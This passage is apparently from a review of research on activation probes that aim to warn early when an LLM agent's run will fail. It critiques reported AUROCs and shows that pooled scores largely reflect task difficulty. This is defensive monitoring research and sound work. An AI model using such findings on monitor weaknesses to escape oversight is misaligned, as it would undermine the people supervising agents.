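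Some of the ScienceWorld test sets look even smaller. None of the 72 accuracies is between 94% and 100%, although one error in 360 steps would give 99.7%. At step 10 on unseen tasks, one layer scores 50% and the other three score 100%, which would fit a test set of two steps. The 75% at steps 8 and 9 would fit a test set of four, and random guessing between two labels gets at least three out of four right 31% of the time. These sizes are inferred from rounded percentages, which larger test sets could also produce. If these estimates are correct, most of the 525 test tasks did not contribute a labelled step at any given point. The conformal rule may have left many steps unlabelled, or the researchers may have tested only a sample.

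The ScienceWorld tables also contain an error. For seen tasks, the layer-8 probe at step 3 has an accuracy of 100% but an F1 of 0.95. A probe with no errors must have an F1 of 1, so at least one of these figures is wrong. The F1 table captioned "seen" fits the accuracy table captioned "unseen" in every cell. The F1 table captioned "unseen" fits the seen accuracies, except in the layer-8 row, where the scores from step 7 onward appear to be shifted one column to the right. The captions of the two F1 tables may therefore be swapped. The accuracy captions could be the swapped ones instead, but then the probes would have done better on unseen tasks than on seen ones. The current version of the paper may have corrected these figures, so it is worth checking before quoting them.

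In the matched tables, the probes on all four layers have an accuracy of 75% and an F1 of 0.86 at step 8 on unseen tasks. With four test steps, these scores mean three correctly identified positive steps and one error. Even with a larger test set, they would mean almost no correctly identified negative steps. Labelling every step "positive" would have done at least as well. The paper's theorem treats success as the positive label. If the F1 scores do too, the probes identified essentially none of the failing steps that an early-warning system needs to detect.

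The labels for seen tasks are lopsided the other way. At step 3, layers 24 and 32 have an accuracy of 93% and an F1 of 0.67, which would fit 14 steps with one true positive, 12 true negatives and one error. Labelling every step "negative" would then be 86% or 93% accurate, depending on the type of error. It would be odd for an agent to have mostly failing steps on familiar tasks and mostly successful ones on unfamiliar tasks, which is another reason to leave open which pair of captions is wrong.

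The mix of labels also weakens the comparison between environments. Always guessing the more common label is about 50% accurate in ALFWorld, where the labels appear to be balanced, but often over 80% accurate in ScienceWorld. This difference may explain part of the gap that Kaur and colleagues attribute to denser rewards. AUROC would have been a better basis for comparison because a constant guess scores 0.5 whatever the mix.

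### Which controls the study includes

Kaur and colleagues use a separate probe for each step, so the step number cannot explain their results. They also test on the environments' own test sets, and one of the ScienceWorld sets contains new kinds of task. They test at four depths and find the signal in more than one layer, but these results do not independently confirm each other because they come from the same test steps.

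The paper reports no shuffled-label control, random projection, length-only baseline or text baseline. Text length could still affect the predictions even with a separate probe for each step, because two runs at step 6 may differ greatly in length. An agent that keeps issuing invalid commands receives short error messages, while one that explores new rooms receives long descriptions. A text baseline would test whether the probes detect anything that these visible replies don't already show. Kaur and colleagues could add all of these controls without running the agent again if they kept the activations and transcripts.

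## How early other probes have signalled failure

Kaur and colleagues' probes were accurate as early as step 2, but the test sets were probably small. Other researchers have tested probes on hundreds or thousands of runs. Their results are hard to compare because they measure "early" from different points. Ruan and colleagues count steps from the start of the run, while *Goal-Drift Probes* counts back from the failure. Silva and colleagues count forward from the current step to a later version of the agent's program.

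### Predicting how a run will end

Ruan and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B in TextCraft and WebShop, running each model 800 times in each environment. Each model attempted 100 TextCraft tasks eight times, with a limit of 20 steps per attempt, and 200 WebShop tasks four times, with a limit of ten steps. The researchers probed the first six steps for signs of eventual failure.

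In TextCraft, the step-1 probe had an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B, when the agent had written one action and the environment had not yet replied. The signal came later in WebShop. For Qwen3-1.7B, the AUROC was 0.591 at step 1, 0.896 at step 3 and above 0.92 after that. For Llama-3.2-3B, it stayed near chance for the first two steps. The abstract's claim that probes predict failure "from the first interaction round" fits TextCraft better than WebShop. The signal may come later in WebShop because the agent has seen no search results at step 1, so much of what will decide the run is still unknown.

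As with Kaur and colleagues' probes, a change in score between steps may partly reflect which runs are still going. This matters most in TextCraft, where many runs end early. WebShop runs last longer, so the rise from 0.591 to 0.896 is harder to explain this way. Early endings also limit how far ahead a probe can warn of failure. If a run ends at step 2, a warning at step 1 comes only one step ahead.

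The behavioural monitor did much worse. Ruan and colleagues describe it as barely better than chance at step 1 and informative only from about step 3 or 4. But this monitor is just a logistic regression on five numbers. Two of them describe earlier steps, which don't exist at step 1. The other three, such as the number of tokens generated, don't identify the task, whereas the probe's vector comes from a model that has read the whole instruction. A fairer comparison at step 1 would be with a text classifier that also reads the instruction. If it matched the probe, the early signal could come from the task alone and not from anything the agent had done.

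Ruan and colleagues also collected 477 runs on 120 ALFWorld tasks for each of the two Qwen models. The early probe reached an AUROC of 0.815 for Qwen-2.5-7B, which succeeded in 250 runs, and 0.764 for Qwen3-1.7B, which succeeded in 106.

*Goal-Drift Probes* reports a much higher figure for the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in the same environment. Its abstract on the ICML 2026 website gives an AUROC of 0.989 for predicting failure "three steps in advance", and 0.97 to 0.98 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With step-number information removed from the activations, the Qwen probes still reached at least 0.939 at every layer. The abstract says the main result is far above a behavioural baseline, a random projection and shuffled labels, but gives no values for them.

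The abstract also does not define "three steps in advance", and the meaning of the 0.989 depends on it. If the researchers counted back from the end of each run, they compared the point three steps before a failed run ended with the point three steps before a success. By then, a successful agent may be carrying the right object to its destination, while a failing one may be repeating invalid commands near the step limit. These situations are much easier to tell apart than two ordinary steps in the middle of a run. If the researchers instead counted back from the first failing action, the result is more impressive, but it depends on how they identified that action. Under either definition, a live monitor would have to score every step, including many where the outcome was still open, because no one would know in advance which step came three before a failure.

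The probes performed worse on new data. The AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 on two collections of runs generated with new random seeds, and 0.88 to 0.90 on about 970 runs from a separate set of ALFWorld tasks. At these values, a probe ranks 9% to 12% of pairs wrongly, roughly ten times as many as at an AUROC of 0.989. Holding out whole types of task within the original collection had not lowered the AUROC, which averaged 0.99, so something about that collection may have helped the probe on every type of task. The results on new data are still strong, and they are a better guide to how the monitor would perform in use.

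*Goal-Drift Probes* also compared the directions that separate different kinds of failure from success. Their cosine similarities were at least 0.79, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The abstract describes this as a single "about-to-fail" axis. But if each direction is a contrast with the same successful runs, some similarity is built in. If the average vectors for successful runs and two unrelated kinds of failure were equal in length and perpendicular to one another, the directions from success to the two failures would have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The 0.79 is still evidence of something shared, though weaker than a comparison with 0 would suggest.

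### Reading a program's state, now and later

Silva and colleagues instead asked whether the activations reveal the current state of the program an agent is editing. They recorded 22,714 runs on 1,231 tasks with Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which also covers languages other than Python. The table shows the best layer's AUROC for the program's current state.

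| Property of the current program | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen3.6, Verified | Qwen3.6, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the benchmark's tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Breaks a test that used to pass | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.50. The correctness probes also worked on the benchmark they were not trained on, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.78 for Qwen3.6 and 0.65 to 0.67 for Laguna.

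A probe can score highly by detecting something simpler than the property in the table. On SWE-bench Pro, the probes for parsing reached 0.76 and 0.73 at the first layer, almost as high as at the best one. The first layer has done little processing, so these probes may mainly recognise the programming language. The probes for passing the tests improve much more in the middle layers, but they could use a different shortcut. The original program fails the tests because the issue hasn't been fixed yet, so a probe that recognised only that the agent had not made an edit would label all those early steps correctly. Comparing against shuffled labels doesn't rule this out, because shuffling removes every link between activations and labels, including this one.

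Silva and colleagues then trained probes to predict the program's state k steps later, with a separate probe for each k up to 50. They left out the last 50 steps of every run so that each probe saw the same positions, which restricts the test to longer runs. For Laguna, the best-layer AUROC for passing the tests fell as follows:

| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.77 | about 0.82 |
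| 25 | about 0.55 | about 0.65 |
| 50 | about 0.52 | about 0.60 |

According to the abstract, performance is "above chance up to roughly 25 steps in advance". The curves flatten there but remain slightly above chance at 50 steps. In practice, a score of 0.55 is a very weak signal.

Even this weak signal may come partly from reading the current program rather than from prediction. A label stays the same until the next edit, and Laguna's median run had two edits on Verified and four on Pro, over about 55 steps. If an agent edits a file at step 10 and makes its next edit at step 40, steps 12 and 37 have the same label. A probe that reads the current program at step 12 will then appear to predict the label 25 steps ahead.

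A simple model shows how much persistence could contribute. Suppose that k steps later the label is still the current one in a fraction q of cases. In the rest it is a fresh draw, with the same proportion of passes but no connection to the current label. A probe that knows only about the present then has the AUROC

A_k = 0.5 + q · (A_0 − 0.5)

where A_0 is its AUROC for the current program. The persisting cases keep the probe's advantage over guessing and the others contribute none. On Verified, A_0 is 0.77, so a q of 19% would produce the 0.55 at 25 steps. On Pro, A_0 is 0.82, so it would take a q of 47% to produce the 0.65. With so few edits per run, both values are plausible. Real labels are less tidy than this model, but it shows that persistence alone could account for the long-range results.

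Silva and colleagues do not report a baseline that always predicts no change. They, or other researchers using the released runs, could also test only the positions where the agent makes an edit between the two steps, or only those where the label changes. Until someone does, the study is good evidence that activations contain information about the current program, but weak evidence that they predict edits the agent has not yet made. The slow decline from 25 to 50 steps also suggests that some of the signal comes from something fixed during the run, such as the difficulty of the task.

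### Runs that agree with each other

Another approach is to run the agent several times on the same question and compare the activations between runs. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, did this with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. The agent searched for documents and attempted each question ten times, giving 988 usable runs. For each question, Mehta and Datta averaged the cosine similarity between activation vectors at the end of step 4 over all pairs of runs. They then compared this average with the variation in run length, measured as the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean number of steps.

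With Llama on HotpotQA, questions with more similar activations had less variable runs. The correlation was −0.35 across 94 questions, which accounts for about 12% of the variation. It came entirely from the easy questions (−0.57) and was close to zero (−0.02) for the hard ones, where a warning would be most useful. The same overall pattern appeared with Qwen-2.5-72B (−0.65), with Phi-3-Medium-14B (−0.36), and with Llama on 50 questions from another benchmark, StrategyQA (−0.83, at step 3).

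The measure also cannot distinguish an agent that has settled on the right answer from one that has settled on a wrong answer. Mehta and Datta compared 62 questions the agent usually answered correctly with 21 it usually got wrong while mostly repeating the same answer. Average similarity was 0.903 in the first group and 0.932 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Linear probes for whether an individual run was correct did no better, with AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.56. This may be partly because the agent got 64 questions right every time and 23 wrong every time, so repeated runs of a question add little information about correctness. The probes had in effect about a hundred examples, each a vector of 8,192 numbers.

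The activations may also not be needed to predict consistency. Runs that retrieve the same documents tend to have similar activations and similar lengths. Mehta and Datta found that how many distinctive words the retrieved texts shared correlated with run length variability at −0.63, more strongly than the activations did. After controlling for this overlap, they detected no relationship between the activations and variability. A monitor that used the activations from three partial runs separated stable from variable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but that test left out the middle 60% of questions. The monitor also requires three runs of the same task, so it could help an operator decide which tasks to run more times but could not warn about a single run.

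### Finding the step that went wrong

Two studies tried to locate the failing step after a run had ended. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* gave transcripts from Who&When to seven open-weight models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models had not produced the runs but read the transcripts as judges, and a probe scored their activations at the end of each step. The method picks the highest-scoring step as the failing one, so it needs the complete run.

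On the shorter runs, which average nine steps, the probes identified the annotated step in 37% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. On the longer runs, which average 29 steps, they did so in 18% to 29%. Random guesses would be right far less often, roughly one time in nine on the shorter runs and one in 29 on the longer ones. The probes also did better than the same models' written answers, a difference the researchers call a "knows-but-won't-say gap". The best of three prompting methods reached 11% to 24% on the shorter runs and 4% to 18% on the longer ones.

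However, the comparison favours the probe because it was trained on annotated runs, while the prompted models received only instructions. The probe may have learned where in a run mistakes usually occur in this benchmark, and the study has no baseline that uses only a step's position to check this. Larger models also did better than the probe when prompted for the answer, with GPT-5.6 Terra reaching 52% on the shorter runs and Claude Opus 4.8 reaching 39% on the longer ones. The test sets were also small. The reported percentages are consistent with 63 shorter and 28 longer runs, so the best probe result on the longer runs would be 8 out of 28, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 49%.

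The researchers also tried to make the models output what the probe had found. They used the annotated training runs to find attention heads (the parts of a layer that select which earlier text to use) that focused on the failing step. They then fed those heads' choice into the heads that wrote the answer. For every model, this raised accuracy above what the best prompt achieved, to 22–38% on the shorter runs and 11–29% on the longer ones. This result is some evidence that the models can use the information, though the method also learned from the annotations.

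*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* used far more data and included a position baseline. It studied Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters solving mathematics problems, with no environment to act in. The researchers generated 144,000 solutions per model and resampled the incorrect ones from many intermediate points. They defined the failing step as the one after which the estimated chance of a correct answer stays at or below 10% for the rest of the solution. This definition is close to Kaur and colleagues' step reward but also takes later steps into account.

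For the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe that read the whole solution placed the failing step within two steps in 46.3% of 2,289 cases. A rule that used only the solution's length to pick a step about the same fraction of the way through each time did so in 46.9%. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging five probes gave a gain of 2.6 percentage points under one training setup and no clear gain under another. At 8 billion parameters, a different probe scored 43%, compared with 50% for the rule.

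These results don't show that the information is absent. The labels came from only 4 to 16 continuations per point, and a software problem often made the probe read an earlier token than intended. For about half the solutions, the final step's reading came from an earlier step. But even with thousands of examples, a probe can appear to locate errors while doing no better than a guess based on length.

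The same activations were better at predicting whether the final answer was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models at the end of the solution. A classifier using eleven text features reached 0.78 and 0.77, so the gap between it and the activations was much smaller than the one Ruan and colleagues found with their simpler monitor. The settings differ too much to attribute this to the monitor alone, but the result shows how much a richer text baseline can narrow the gap.

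A probe with an AUROC of 0.81 can still miss many failures. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe gave at least a 50% chance of success to 81% of the wrong solutions that had passed a point of no return partway through, and to 47% of those that another attempt could still have rescued. Only about 17% of all solutions were wrong, so a well-calibrated probe will rarely put the chance of success below 50%. A threshold above 50% would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms.

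The probe's prediction also changed little when a solution became unrecoverable. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the predicted chance of success was 3.5 percentage points lower at the failing step than at the solution's other steps, but only 0.5 points lower than at steps at a similar position. For the smaller model, the position-matched comparison showed no clear difference.

### The results side by side

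The table groups the results by what the probe had to do. Only the first group directly concerns early warning of a failed run.

| Task | Study | Model and setting | Runs | Lead time | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the final outcome | Ruan and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B, TextCraft | 800 | From step 1 to the end, at most 19 steps | AUROC 0.86 | Five behavioural features, barely above chance |
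| Predict the final outcome | Ruan and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, WebShop | 800 | From step 1 or 3 to the end, at most 9 or 7 steps | AUROC 0.591 at step 1, 0.896 at step 3 | Same features, barely above chance at step 1 |
| Predict the final outcome | *Goal-Drift Probes* | Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | About 970 in one test set | Three steps, not defined in the abstract | AUROC 0.989, or 0.88–0.91 on new collections | Behavioural, random-projection and shuffled-label baselines, no values in the abstract |
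| Predict the final outcome | *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes* | Qwen3 4B and 8B, mathematics | 144,000 per model | None, read at the end of the solution | AUROC 0.81 | Text features, 0.78 and 0.77 |
| Read the present state | Silva and colleagues | Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, code | 22,714 | None | AUROC up to 0.83 for passing the tests | Shuffled labels, 0.50 |
| Predict a later state | Silva and colleagues | Laguna-XS.2, code | About 7,000 runs of 50 steps or more | 25 steps | AUROC about 0.55 (Verified) and 0.65 (Pro) | Guessing, 0.50; no "no change" baseline |
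| Predict consistency between runs | Mehta and Datta | Llama-3.1-70B, HotpotQA | 988 | From step 4 to the end | Correlation −0.35 | Similarity of retrieved text, −0.63 |
| Locate the error | *A Mechanistic Study* | Seven models as judges, Who&When | 184 in the benchmark | None, read after the run | 37–48% (shorter runs), 18–29% (longer) | Best prompt for the same model, 11–24% and 4–18% |
| Locate the error | *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes* | Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 2,289 | None, read after the solution | 46.3% within two steps | Length rule, 46.9% |

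## Does the warning concern this run or only a hard task?

Nearly all the detection scores so far come from comparing failed and successful runs pooled across many different tasks. Such a score can reflect how hard the tasks are rather than how each run is going, which is the most serious objection to the results in the previous section.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate it with two issues from Django, a web framework written in Python. The same agent attempted each issue ten times, solving django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. A predictor could give every run of the easier task a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the harder task 0.9 without using any information from the runs themselves.

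Ten runs failed and ten succeeded, which makes 100 pairs of one failed and one successful run. In 81 pairs, the failed run comes from the harder task and the successful run from the easier one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task and have the same score, so each pair counts as half. The remaining pair is the one failure on the easier task and the one success on the harder task, which the predictor ranks incorrectly. The pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90.

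Within either task, all ten scores are identical, so the AUROC is 0.5.

### Splitting the score in two

Call each combination of a model and a task a unit. Unit u has F_u failed runs and S_u successful ones, and A_u is the AUROC computed only between those runs. The within-task AUROC is the average over units, weighted by the number of pairs in each:

A_within = Σ F_u S_u A_u / Σ F_u S_u

A unit whose runs all ended the same way has no pairs and drops out. The pooled AUROC then splits into two parts:

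A_pool = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross

w = Σ F_u S_u / (Σ F_u · Σ S_u)

A_cross is the AUROC over pairs from different units, and w is the share of all pairs that come from the same unit. In the Django example, w is 0.18, A_within is 0.5 and A_cross is 81/82, or about 0.99, which gives a pooled AUROC of 0.90.

With two tasks, 18% of the pairs come from the same task. This share shrinks as the number of tasks grows, because same-task pairs increase in proportion to the number of tasks and total pairs increase with its square. On the 500 coding tasks that Laguna-XS.2 attempted ten times each, w is 0.068%. On a collection with 6,306 tasks it is 0.0034%, so in both cases more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind a pooled AUROC are between different tasks. If a detector on the Laguna runs improved from chance to perfect ranking within tasks while A_cross stayed the same, its pooled AUROC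 would rise by about 0.0003.

A good detector of failing runs and a good detector of hard tasks can have the same pooled AUROC, so this score alone isn't enough to distinguish them. This does not mean that difficulty accounts for 99.93% of a detector's score, because a monitor that recognised every failing run would also rank the pairs from different tasks correctly.

### How far difficulty alone can go

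Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues built a "difficulty oracle" to find out how high a pooled score can get without any information from the run. It scores each run by how often the same model's other attempts at the task failed. For the within-task score, they use the unit's plain failure rate, because leaving out the current run would distort the ranking. In django-10914, for example, leaving it out would give the failed run a score of 0/9 and each successful run 1/9, so the oracle would rank every pair the wrong way round.

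They tested the oracle on 80,036 runs by three Llama-3 models using SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent. Its pooled AUROC was the 0.945 quoted earlier, but among runs of the same task it was 0.500. On the SWE-rebench collection of 67,074 coding runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, the pooled AUROC was 0.974. On tau2-bench, which tests tool use outside coding in areas such as retail and telecoms, a similar oracle had a median pooled AUROC of 0.855 across 18 combinations of domain, model and agent configuration.

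The oracle needs the outcomes of earlier attempts, which an operator does not have for a new task. A predictor that used only the issue text and repository name reached 0.598 and 0.616 on the two coding collections, so difficulty is not always easy to estimate in advance. However, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor by Ge and colleagues (2026) that reached 0.841 on held-out SWE-bench Verified tasks from properties of the task alone.

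They also tested monitors from other researchers. One, by Cho and colleagues (2026), reduces a run to a sequence of activity types. Shi and colleagues (2026) built another, EarlyEval, to end benchmark runs early. The table compares pooled and within-task scores.

| Predictor | Runs | Uses the current run? | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty oracle | SWE-agent | No | 0.945 | 0.500 |
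| Issue text and repository | SWE-agent | No | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| Behavioural features, step 5 | SWE-agent | Yes | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Cho and colleagues' monitor, step 1 | SWE-agent | Yes | 0.565 | 0.507 |
| Behavioural features, steps 2 to 20 | SWE-rebench | Yes | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |
| EarlyEval, before the agent acts | SWE-rebench | No | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |
| EarlyEval, end of the run | SWE-rebench | Yes | up to 0.77 | below 0.58 |

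EarlyEval gets most of its pooled score before the agent has done anything. In a third collection, from the assistant benchmark LiveClawBench, a predictor using only the outcomes of the model's other attempts at the task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.894. Adding features of the complete current run raised this only to 0.923.

### Activations compared on runs of the same task

Activations might still contain information about a run that its text does not show. To test this, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used runs released by Silva and colleagues, in which Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B each made ten attempts at each of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They fed the recorded tokens back through each model and trained probes on the activations after steps 1, 3, 5 and 10.

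Within tasks, the probes averaged 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen3.6. Only one combination of layer and step for Qwen3.6, which reached 0.551, remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and no combination did for Laguna.

The three-feature length baseline had beaten the best Laguna probe in pooled AUROC at every checkpoint, but it did no better here, at 0.502 to 0.503. Length seems to help in the pooled comparison because tasks with longer histories fail at different rates from tasks with shorter ones. Among attempts at the same task after the same number of steps, length is almost useless for predicting the outcome.

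A score near 0.5 could also come from a test too small to detect an effect. The standard error for Laguna was 0.0193, so the test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.054 (about 2.8 standard errors) at the usual 5% significance level. The researchers therefore rule out within-task AUROCs of about 0.554 or more on this model, but not smaller ones such as 0.53. This claim is slightly strong, because the test would miss a true AUROC of 0.554 one time in five, but the 95% confidence interval around 0.513 gives a similar upper limit of about 0.55.

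This is good evidence against a strong early signal in these runs, but it leaves several possibilities open:

- The researchers probed only two models, both on coding tasks, and only every tenth layer.
- They stopped at step 10, while the median run has 55 steps for Laguna and 39 for Qwen3.6.
- To save memory, they excluded Laguna runs of more than 16,000 tokens, which reduced the tasks with both outcomes from 203 to 142. The median run in Silva and colleagues' whole collection has about 36,000 tokens, so the limit probably removed most of the Laguna runs and kept unusually short ones.
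- They trained the probes to predict outcomes across tasks. If task difficulty is the easiest thing to learn from the activations, a probe trained this way may learn it and miss a fainter signal about the run.

To address the training problem for behavioural features, they trained a predictor directly on pairs of runs from the same task. Its within-task AUROC was 0.526 after step 1, 0.535 after step 3 and 0.547 after step 5, only a little better than before. They report no such predictor for activations.

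The pooled score also affects how far the result carries over. On Laguna, the gap between pooled and within-task AUROC was 0.107, so the pooled score was probably only around 0.62. This is much lower than the 0.81 and 0.86 that Ruan and colleagues found at step 1 for two models in TextCraft. The coding study therefore did not show that task difficulty explains scores that high. It describes the early signal as "weak rather than absent".

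It also doesn't contradict the 0.83 that Silva and colleagues obtained from the same Qwen3.6 runs. Their probes predicted whether the program passed its tests at that moment, they used positions from the whole run, and the score was pooled. Some of the 0.83 may still reflect difficulty, since a program is more likely to pass at any given point if the issue is easy to fix. The data include up to ten runs per task, so they could show how much of the probes' predictive power remains when the task is held fixed.

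### Later steps and weaker agents

Some of the data contain signals about the run itself, mostly at later steps. In a fixed group of 63,657 SWE-agent runs of at least ten steps, the within-task AUROC of behavioural predictors rose from 0.509 after step 1 to 0.598 after step 10. Among the runs that reached 20 steps, it was 0.653. For the two models in the activation study, behavioural features were near chance at the early steps and reached 0.656 only on complete runs.

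This is plausible because attempts at the same task start from identical text and have had little chance to diverge after one action. By step 10, one attempt may have found the faulty function while another is still editing the wrong file.

But the score did not rise in the SWE-rebench runs, where it stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from step 2 to step 20. The choice of features does not seem to be the reason, because when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues applied the SWE-rebench features to the SWE-agent runs, the scores changed by at most 0.035. The difference between the models is a more likely explanation. Qwen3-Coder-480B, which produced the SWE-rebench runs, solved about 48% of its tasks, while the Llama-3 models used in the SWE-agent runs solved about 17% of theirs, though the tasks were different.

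Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC was lower for more capable models, with a correlation of −0.662 (p = 0.0038). It was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The SWE-agent runs show the same pattern. After ten steps, AUROC was 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one. Weak agents may fail in more recognisable ways, such as repeating invalid commands, while a strong agent's failed run may look competent until the end. The study did not test this explanation, and the models differ in more than capability.

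The scores for individual models are also imprecise. LiveClawBench has three attempts per model and task, so a task with both outcomes provides two pairs. With 500 such tasks across 17 models, an average model has about 29 tasks and 59 pairs. With so few pairs, a detector that guessed would often score anywhere between 0.42 and 0.58. The scores of the two strongest models could therefore occur with no signal, and the trend across all 17 models is more informative than any single score.

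If the trend is real, the activation probes of Ruan and colleagues could provide more information about individual runs than the coding study found, because they were tested on models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Success with such small models would also be weak evidence that a monitor would work on a much stronger agent.

### A high score that disappears within problems

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) started from a high pooled score in mathematical reasoning, where a model writes one long solution with no environment to respond. An earlier study by Joey David (2025) had reported an AUROC of 0.84 for a probe that predicted, within the first few tokens, whether the final answer would be correct. That study used one solution per problem, so no two runs shared a problem and w was exactly zero. Even a high score therefore could not show whether the probe's predictions depended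 on the attempt or the problem.

Bulut reconstructed the experiment with public data consisting of 128 problems, each with 256 solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Four tokens into the solution, the probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the original result. Bulut then applied the same probe to pairs of solutions to the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough correct and incorrect answers. The AUROC fell to 0.496, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.466 to 0.527. This within-problem AUROC was indistinguishable from chance at all ten points tested, from token 4 to token 512.

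The pooled score also fell quickly, to about 0.55 by token 32. Bulut interprets this to mean that the activations at first reflect the problem statement the model has just read, and that this information becomes harder to extract as the model writes.

A probe trained across problems might miss information about the attempt, so Bulut also trained one after subtracting each problem's average activation from those of its solutions, which prevented the probe from using differences between problems. This probe scored 0.490 at token 4, 0.556 at token 32 and between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. Separate analyses of each problem found a strong early signal in three of the 22, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 at token 4. In two of those three, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the correct ones because the model had answered without reasoning first. The three problems accounted for only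 84 of 2,178 failures. Bulut ran these checks after seeing the main results, so they are exploratory, but they suggest that an early warning about a particular attempt is possible for some unusual failures.

The same study shows that a predictor can get a high pooled score with little information about difficulty. Scoring each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions by the outcomes of the other attempts at the same problem gave an AUROC of 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. That is within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 reported for published probes on reasoning models.

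These findings may not apply to agents. The within-problem test covers only one 7-billion-parameter model, mathematics problems, and the first 512 tokens. Bulut also took the activations from a compressed version of the model, whose top prediction matched the recorded token about 91% of the time. An agent receives new information from its environment at every step, which can make two attempts diverge in ways that a single written solution cannot.

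Activations may reveal task difficulty even earlier. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains probes on activations from before the model writes its first token. It measures difficulty partly by a model's expected success rate over repeated samples, so the same question can be hard for one model and easy for another. A probe that predicts success from these activations cannot be detecting a mistake in the attempt, because the attempt has not begun.

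### Probes that recognise the format

Runs of the same task also share its wording and layout, and a probe can detect these instead of the intended property. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 750 questions from three benchmarks. They treated each benchmark as a test of a different kind of reasoning, either deduction, induction or abduction (inferring the best explanation). A linear probe on layer 32 identified the assigned kind with 100% accuracy.

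A probe for the benchmark's name was also 100% accurate. Each kind of reasoning came from only one benchmark, so the two labels were interchangeable. The questions differed in format too, with two possible answers for abduction and four for the others. The researchers then removed from the activations everything that a linear model could predict from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response. The probe's accuracy dropped to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

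Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the separation came entirely from format, but the experiment does not establish this. The labels for benchmark and kind of reasoning coincide, so removing everything related to the benchmark also removes everything related to the kind of reasoning. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented deduction and induction differently. They acknowledge that the control may remove genuine signal, and suggest leaving the benchmark's name out of the control. The study does establish that perfect accuracy on such data is not enough to tell whether the separation comes from format or reasoning.

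Comparing attempts at the same task avoids this problem. Both attempts in a pair have the same instruction and format, so researchers do not have to subtract their effects from the activations and risk removing the signal too.

### Why holding out tasks is not enough

A probe can learn what hard tasks have in common even when all runs of a task stay on the same side of the split between training and test data, just as it could learn which software repositories tend to produce failures. This alone can produce a high AUROC. For example, an ALFWorld test set might contain only new tasks, with equal numbers of runs for placing one object and for placing two. At the success rates quoted earlier, 95% for one object and 20% for two, a detector that only recognised the type of task would have a pooled AUROC of 0.88. It would probably score lower on a test set with all six types, because the other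 success rates fall between these two.

The problem remains when a predictor is tested on tasks left out of its training data. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this way on coding tasks and still found a gap between pooled and within-task scores. Ge and colleagues' 0.841 also came from tasks that were not in their predictor's training data.

Testing on held-out task types removes part of the problem if researchers compute the AUROC separately for each type, because they then compare only runs of the same type. *Goal-Drift Probes* reports a mean AUROC of 0.99 for held-out types. If this is an average of separate scores for each type, differences between types cannot explain it. Tasks of the same type can still vary in difficulty, for instance because the object is harder to find in some rooms.

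### What the existing runs could show

Neither of the two studies with the highest early-warning scores reports a within-task AUROC. The abstract of *Goal-Drift Probes* gives none, but it reports that probes could identify the agent's task with 83.4% balanced accuracy, so the activations contain information about the task. The study's main score may come from late in the run. If so, a strong signal there would be compatible with the weak early signals in the coding data.

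Ruan and colleagues report only pooled scores for each step, but they ran every TextCraft task eight times and every WebShop task four times. They could therefore compute the within-task AUROC without running the agent again. The precision of the result would depend on how many tasks had both outcomes. For a detector that guesses, the standard deviation of the within-task AUROC is

σ = √(Σ F_u S_u (F_u + S_u + 1) / 12) / Σ F_u S_u

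If 40 of the 100 TextCraft tasks each had four failures and four successes, there would be 640 pairs and σ would be about 0.034, small enough to detect a within-task AUROC of roughly 0.6 or higher. If 80 of the 200 WebShop tasks each had two failures and two successes, σ would be about 0.036. Later steps would have fewer pairs because some runs would already have ended.

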